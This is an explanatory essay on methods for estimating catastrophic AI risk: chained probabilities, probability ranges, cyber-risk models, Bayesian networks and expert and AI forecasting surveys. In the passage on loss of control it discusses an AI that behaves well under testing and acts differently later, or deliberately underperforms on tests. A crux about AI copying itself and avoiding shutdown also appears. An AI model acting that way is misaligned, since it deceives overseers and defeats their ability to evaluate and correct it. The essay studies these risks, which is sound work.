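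Carlsmith intends his probabilities to include this updating, but he lists failure to update as a possible bias in his estimate. He also lists a general reluctance to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the product with each added premise.

A chain can also leave out routes to the same disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or a system that doesn't meet the full description in the first premise might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. The estimate also excludes other kinds of disaster, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

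Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that it may be more natural to treat the disaster as something that can happen in many ways than as something that requires many conditions. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's framing focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should consider what it takes to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

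The choice between these framings can reverse the result. A cautious forecaster might never assign more than 80% to any single step. If disaster requires five steps, the forecaster's estimate of the risk is at most $0.8^5$, or 33%. If safety requires five steps, the estimated chance of safety is at most 33%, so the estimated risk is at least 67%, even though the forecaster has the same habit and the same knowledge of AI.

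Carlsmith replied, in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that some events really do need many conditions, and a forecaster who estimates the total directly may overlook them. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, and rephrased it in terms of what would have to go right. These checks are weaker than they look, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep the numbers consistent.

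Another commenter in the same discussion objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. That is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes a low estimate is the modest one. But the objection doesn't show that 5% is wrong, because people are rightly more than 95% confident that many imaginable disasters won't happen.

Other critics object that the probability given to each step is a guess, so multiplying six of them produces a guess that only looks precise. Splitting up a problem does reduce error when the mistakes are independent, because some of them cancel. If six estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. But if all six are wrong in the same direction, the factor is about 11. Carlsmith made all of his estimates himself, so his optimism or pessimism at the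 time may well have skewed them in the same direction.

Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. He published the numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" gives others less to disagree with, and because people who care about the future act on some view of it even if they never write it down. The method does work for locating disagreements. Two people with totals of 1% and 30% can use the table to find out whether they disagree about how hard alignment is or how well the world would respond to a disaster.

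### Drawing whole ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't decide whether a premise deserves 20% or 70% can use the whole range in the calculation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, shows why this can matter. The paradox is that we see no other civilizations even though our galaxy has so many stars. In a simplified example, the paper multiplies nine unknown factors to get the chance that a given star has a civilization. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2.

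If you use the midpoint of 0.1 for each factor, the chance of a civilization is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none would be around $10^{-44}$. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations because some galaxies have a huge number.

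Alex Bates applied this idea to AI in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). Bates assigned a probability distribution to each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, combined the distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation, and reported a risk of 1.6%. The risk was low in most of the simulated worlds and very high in a minority.

The main objection is that 1.6% is a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean of two numbers is half their sum, while the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The geometric mean is never larger, and it is far smaller when the numbers are far apart. Suppose AI has either a 40% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, about 20%, while the geometric mean is 2%.

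$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{0.4 + 0.001}{2} \approx 20\% \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.001} = 2\%$$

Among 2,000 planets, half of each type, about 400 of the dangerous ones and one of the safe ones would suffer a catastrophe. A person who doesn't know which type of planet they are on therefore faces a risk of 401 in 2,000, or about 20%. The geometric mean understates this risk tenfold.

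The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasts from different people. If one expert says 40% and another 0.1%, the rules of probability don't determine how to merge their estimates, and some studies of forecasting tournaments favour the geometric mean of the odds. But the forecast closest to zero has a large influence on the result. If the second expert changed from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean of the two probabilities would fall from 2% to 0.2%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 20%.

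The Fermi calculation answers a different type of question, so it doesn't have this problem. The chance that a galaxy is empty depends on how widely the number of civilizations varies, even if the average stays the same, whereas the probability of a single catastrophe depends only on the average risk. If the inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so sampling from whole ranges gives the same answer as multiplying the averages. For instance, if each premise in Carlsmith's table independently takes its low or high value with equal probability, the arithmetic mean over all 64 combinations is 6%, the same as the product of the six averages, while the geometric mean is 3.5%.

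Ranges are still useful because using them changes the average when the inputs move together, as in the example that went from 6% to 17.8%. They also show how much there is to learn. If half of the possible worlds are fairly safe and half are very dangerous, research that could tell us which kind we are in would be very valuable, but a single figure of 20% doesn't show this.

### A method built on cyberattacks

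Carlsmith's probabilities rest on one person's judgement. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published a more structured method, which estimates expected harm in dollars per year. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a hacking threshold from the same kind of quantity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine types of attack. A companion overview, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), explains the underlying idea that a capability score is an input to a risk model and that treating it as the output is a mistake.

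The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues discarded those that were unrealistic, rare, or too similar to others, and kept nine. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by state-backed attackers.

They then calculate each scenario's expected harm much as Anterola and colleagues do, but they split the yearly number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. The following numbers for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, are invented.

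| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $129 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected harm grows 2.6 times. A test that only measured whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss much of this increase.

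The analysts calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and stealing data. When an attacker can try two methods at a stage and needs only one to work, the analysts add the two chances and subtract the chance that both work, so independent methods with chances of 30% and 20% give 44%.

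The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. The analysts can use police reports, case studies and data from security companies, mostly from the last two or three years, before many criminals used AI. An outside expert reviews every model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

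Next, the analysts choose benchmarks to represent the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rejected benchmarks that were already saturated or relied on multiple-choice questions, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which is central to email fraud, so for that stage they had to assume that hacking skill is a rough guide to this ability.

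The fifth step connects the benchmark to the real world and relies on judgement more than any other step. Experts answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that AI to write working malware?" For each answer, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their reasons and answer again. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make up to 50 sets of estimates.

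Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's ranges, to avoid mixing one expert's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Because the work took a long time, the nine covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the roles of five fictional experts.

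According to the models, AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. That AI solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Expected harm rose again for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. By April 2026, AI models could take over an entire simulated company network, so the estimates for the hypothetical AI may now be the better guide.

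For large-company ransomware and state espionage, the estimated harm was lower with AI than without it. Claude's explanation was that clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. This is possible, but part of the drop is an artefact. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise the average. Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even when it predicted little change.

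In the ransomware scenario, human experts and Claude both gave estimates, and the result depended heavily on whose were used. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, Claude's estimates were up to 70% lower. When the estimates for each step were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

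The human experts also disagreed with each other, and disagreed more on the harder benchmark tasks. One gave an estimate three times lower than the value without AI, apparently having ignored that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts should be less certain when their estimates are further from the others', but the correlation between uncertainty and this distance averaged only 0.38, ranging from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

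The models have other limits. They leave out most of what defenders might do with AI and assume that criminals get past every safeguard, both of which raise the estimate. They also handle rare, enormous losses badly, because experts gave ranges for the average damage but not for the worst case, and this probably lowers the estimate.

Even so, people can check some of the results. One of the models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out so many more attacks that security companies would notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics don't change, its inputs need revising. People can't test Carlsmith's table this way until the later steps happen.

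### Steps that depend on each other

Steps often share a cause, and multiplying their average probabilities then gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of completing each of two steps, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance for each step is 50%, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of completing both. The correct figure is 34%, the average of 64% for skilled attackers and 4% for the rest.

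A Bayesian network keeps track of such links in a diagram, where each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Every node has a probability for each possible state of its causes. In this example, skill would be one node with arrows to both stages. If an analyst then learns that an attacker got through the first stage, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of passing the second stage rises from 50% to 68%. People who commit the multiple stage fallacy forget to make this update.

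Murray and colleagues use a simplified network in which each stage depends on the one before it and on the benchmark score. The network does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, even though easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as a basis for deciding when the risk from an AI system has become intolerable, mainly because a network can combine different types of evidence, such as benchmark scores, expert attacks on the system and reports of real crimes, and can be updated as more arrives. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in about a month. If analysts had thought it 50% likely that AI could replace an attacker's expertise, and such a case is four times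 more likely when it can than when it can't, they should raise their estimate to 80%. Every estimate in the network that depends on that one would change too.

Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people with false messages. They divide AI's effect into more convincing text, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume, and also consider how AI helps defenders. They don't propose a single threshold. A network makes the assumptions visible and keeps them consistent, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

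### Rough bands and imagined disasters

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, tracing how failures could combine into an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method can't be applied to AI unchanged. An engineer can calculate a power grid's risk from how often its generators, lines and transformers fail, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also develop ways to fail that its designers never considered, which the paper compares to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

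Their solution is to have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, which can span a factor of ten or more, instead of estimating exact probabilities. Assessors write down their evidence and assumptions. They also work through a checklist of the system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, so that they don't consider only familiar dangers.

Probability ranges avoid false precision, but multiplying three steps of 1% to 10% each gives a range from one in a million to one in a thousand. That is narrow enough to rank dangers that differ greatly, but often too wide to tell whether a system meets a strict limit.

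All these methods need a list of scenarios, and the list may be incomplete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the central difficulty with advanced AI, since analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They also warn against treating the worst past event as the worst possible one, a mistake they call the Lucretius problem.

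Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat this regularly, so that more events move from unimagined to imagined. Their starting point is a standard insurance formula:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from each, and $X(t)$ is the total loss. If a kind of catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years and costs $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Each new story adds a term to the total, but the underwriters can give a vivid and implausible story very little weight. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to be independent so that the writers' enthusiasm doesn't influence the prices.

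Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. For 2024, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind speed. No such attack had happened, but insurers could estimate the losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover. They did not have to estimate the chance of an attack. For AI, the underwriters would need to estimate both the losses and their probability, with no claims history for either.

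### Why loss of control is harder

Murray and colleagues have tested their method only on cyberattacks, but they expect it to work for other dangers, including loss of control over AI, because these also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The structure does carry over, and Carlsmith's six premises already have roughly this form, but the inputs are hard to determine.

The cyber models start from a world without AI and estimate how much AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control over AI has no such starting point. Multiplying doesn't work for the number of AI takeovers per year, because that number is zero without AI. An expert would have to estimate the absolute number directly. The same problem occurs with entirely new types of cyberattack, which the method also doesn't cover.

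The steps also lack historical data. Investigators know roughly how often a fraudulent email leads to a stolen password, but they have no record of how often an AI that has done $1 trillion of damage goes on to disempower humanity, and no similar event on which to base an estimate. An expert's range for that step would reflect little more than the expert's beliefs.

A capable AI that wanted power might also behave well while people were testing it or could still correct it, then act differently later. Carlsmith describes this possibility, including systems that wait a long time after their release. The probability of a step would then depend on what the AI knows about the people trying to estimate it, whereas a network's defences don't change because somebody has estimated the chance of getting through them.

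Murray and colleagues discuss the case in which an AI deliberately underperforms on tests. This would affect every step at once, because all the benchmark scores in the risk model would be too low. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the tests are accurate and 20% if the AI has fooled the testers, and there is a 5% chance that it has. The total risk is then about 1.1%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the AI has fooled the testers. Knowing whether the tests can be trusted would matter far more than estimating the individual steps more carefully.

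Touzet and colleagues found that regulators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power don't rely on probabilities alone. They also require guarantees, based on the machine's design, that certain failures can't happen. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their systems on data instead of specifying how each part works. The risks with the worst data therefore also lack any other form of assurance.

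Smaller failures could supply some of the missing history. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure before people stop them. Analysts could count these incidents and record how often people contained them, which would help in estimating his fourth premise. These records would help much less with his fifth, because humanity would have recovered from every incident counted.

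## What do experts and forecasters say when asked for a probability?

Analysts who break a disaster into steps need a probability for each step, and they have no records for the last steps towards losing control of AI. In forecasting studies, the organisers instead ask people for the probability of the whole event, and each person judges privately how capable AI will become, how dangerous that would be and how well the world would respond.

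### A rule in place of a scale

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule that specifies what counts as the event, the deadline, and who decides whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys count an event as a catastrophe if more than one in ten people living when a five-year period begins are dead when it ends, and as an AI catastrophe if AI directly caused those deaths. Forecasters with quite different ideas of superintelligence can all answer, because the rule specifies deaths and dates but no level of AI ability.

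A forecaster's probability still depends on the unknown level of ability. Each forecaster has to do something like the sum over levels of ability in their head, and reports only the total. Two people who both say 2% may agree on little else. One may think superintelligence is 90% likely and has a 2.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other puts those chances at 4% and 50%.

A rule can also leave out events that matter. If an AI took over every government without killing anyone, the catastrophe question would resolve as "no". In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count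 because Anthropic had already released them.

Forecasting questions about AI capability are harder to define precisely than questions about deaths, so organisers often appoint a judge to decide the outcome. One question in a 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In a survey on how fast AI progress might accelerate, METR (2025) defined a model's quality by how an imaginary panel of experts would rate its economic value relative to other models. The experts surveyed gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

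When a forecast will be scored by people's judgment, it is partly a prediction of that judgment. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to its panel and asked what share of the members would pick each description as the best match for 2030. On average the experts expected 23% to pick "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23%.

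### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are dated. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants first made forecasts in private, then argued in teams, with cash prizes for persuasive explanations.

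The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster ended with 9% and 1%. The groups differed most about AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director gave the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%.

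The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight on even this change, because news during the tournament may have caused it. He described exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

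People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect how fragile the forecaster thinks the world is, whatever the danger.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In spring 2023 the institute held more intensive discussions with a smaller group. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community, whose members often work on AI risk, and through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

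The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that, over eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. The remaining disagreement probably wasn't due to lack of effort, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

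The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body will find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the 1% chance by the 1% risk gives 0.01%, so only a tenth of the sceptics' total risk comes from scenarios in which testers find this by 2030. Without that finding, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. For the study's median pair of forecasters, learning the answer to a top crux would on average narrow a gap of more than 20 percentage points by only about one point.

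The two groups made similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If all the risk comes from such systems, the sceptics' final estimate implies a 0.13% chance of existential catastrophe once they exist, and the concerned group's implies 23%. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability. A perfect capability metric would barely have narrowed that disagreement, unless the groups interpreted the description of these systems very differently.

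The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the study thought this was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from something else.

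### Surveys of AI specialists

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but require much less thought from each. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Only 17% of those invited replied.

An older survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), shows that wording affects forecasts. It asked about dates in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers on every prediction question, and the paper averaged them.

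MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do catastrophic harm by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers advise against combining the estimates, because the categories overlap and the scenarios interact. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. Assuming sensible, affordable precautions, the experts put five risks above 10%.

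### The 2026 panel and the AI forecasters

The current expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same pool of people every few months to track how their views change. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed its first forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They attributed about half of the variation in the answers to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Arvind Narayanan advises the panel, although he argued in a co-written essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for policy.

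In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model gives a probability, and the headline figure is the median of the four. The models can answer hundreds of questions and update their answers as news arrives. The institute compared the models' first results with the panel's.

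| Death of at least 10% of humanity | Experts, May to June 2026 | AI models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The AI models give higher risk estimates than the experts for every date, and they attribute a larger share of the risk to AI. Their estimates also differ from each other. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. A few weeks after the launch, Harford put the dashboard's 2050 figure at less than 5%, so it seems to have moved by a percentage point or more in that time.

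The dashboard also covers the smaller, checkable disasters from which Harford hopes to learn about larger ones. Its thresholds combine different kinds of harm. One is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates a death with $2.2 million in damage, and a series of cyberattacks could cross it without killing anybody.

For 2050, the panel gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and 2% to an AI catastrophe. Every catastrophe would also count as one of the smaller events, so learning only that a smaller event will happen should raise the 2% to $2/62$, or about 3.2%. This suggests that a smaller event would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Forecasters can also be right about the smaller events and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often they grow into larger ones.

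### Conditional forecasts

In a conditional forecast, forecasters estimate how likely a disaster is if AI reaches a certain level of ability. They therefore don't have to predict AI progress, and anyone can apply the estimate once testers have measured that ability.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reaches certain levels, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anyone can check whether AI has reached that score, but experts still have to judge how dangerous it would be. The test measures advice, whereas materials and manual skill may be the main obstacles to an attack.

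The panel's 2026 survey applied the same idea to AI catastrophe. Its two conditions were slow progress by 2030, in which AI is still an assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI at least matches the best humans.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Without a condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
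| Implied chance of the rapid world | 24% | 25% | 38% |

The last row is a back-calculation that assumes the two worlds are the only possible ones. The implied chance should be the same in every column, because both worlds are defined by what happens before 2030. It is nearly the same for the first two dates, so the experts' answers are fairly consistent. The 2100 figure differs, either because the medians don't combine exactly or because the worlds in between matter more by then.

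The table also shows that someone who became certain of rapid progress, but otherwise accepted the panel's views, would raise their estimate of the risk by 2050 only from 2% to 5%. To reach the 20% or more that concerned forecasters give, they would also have to think rapid progress is more dangerous than the panel does. Some panellists wrote that they think this danger is limited because they expect smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity.

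A conditional probability doesn't measure cause and effect. Rapid progress may tend to come with an arms race or weak regulation, which would raise the risk by themselves. This isn't a problem for the sum over levels of ability, since $P(K \mid c)$ is meant to cover everything that tends to be true when AI reaches level $c$. But a government that wants to know what it would gain by slowing AI down needs the causal effect, which could be much smaller.

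It is also unclear whether AI models are good at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now experimenting with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to find the true conditional and causal probabilities, which nobody can do with history.

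### How accurate have these forecasters been?

Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. AI progress was much faster than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
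|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Together, the outcomes provide little more evidence that experts are the better forecasters of AI than a single outcome would, because all four resulted from the same faster-than-expected progress in language models. If the outcomes were independent, the combined evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

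Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. A good score on ordinary questions is limited evidence of skill at forecasting superintelligence risk, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen does well on most questions and would keep a good record right up to an unprecedented disaster.

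The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. Karger had expected unclear results, because people who disagreed about the long-run risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, since an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the respondents were mostly people with a few years' experience in AI, and that three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on benchmarks is evidence for their views on how fast AI will progress, but it has little bearing on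 their views about extinction.

AI forecasters have improved faster than predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test by 2028. A model matched them in July 2026. In September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

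AI forecasters share human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten lists among their underestimates of AI progress. Some experts think these misses are one long correlated error that may not continue. Others suspect the method, because superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly for a technology that keeps doing new things. The institute's staff doubt that prompting can fix this, because a model told to assume fast progress just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

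### Small numbers and self-selected respondents

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on these figures comes from the institute's online survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were close to those in the tournament, including a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When the institute showed the same people eight to ten known probabilities of rare events and repeated the question, the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

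The examples may have corrected the answers of people who can't tell 2% from one in 300,000, or they may have pulled answers down towards the small numbers shown. When the institute removed the lowest examples, several people picked the lowest one that remained, perhaps to express that the risk is tiny. Some readers suspect that percentages push estimates up because people mostly use them for fairly likely events.

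A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who already have considered views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but by September 2024 the institute hadn't tested it on either group. If the format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of just 60, a ten-thousandth of the factor for the public, the figure would fall to about 0.006%. To find better formats, Karger's team is using questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting or a lightning strike.

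The choice of respondents can also push the estimates up. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters. People who consider extinction a silly topic are unlikely to spend four months debating it. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them have chosen careers that make sense only if the risk is substantial, so their median can't be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general, though it could still be right.

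Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within about two years, and Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to AI, distant dates or unprecedented events. The institute has tried to test judgement on distant events by checking how well people predict each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates, but predicting other people's answers is a different skill from judging whether they are right.

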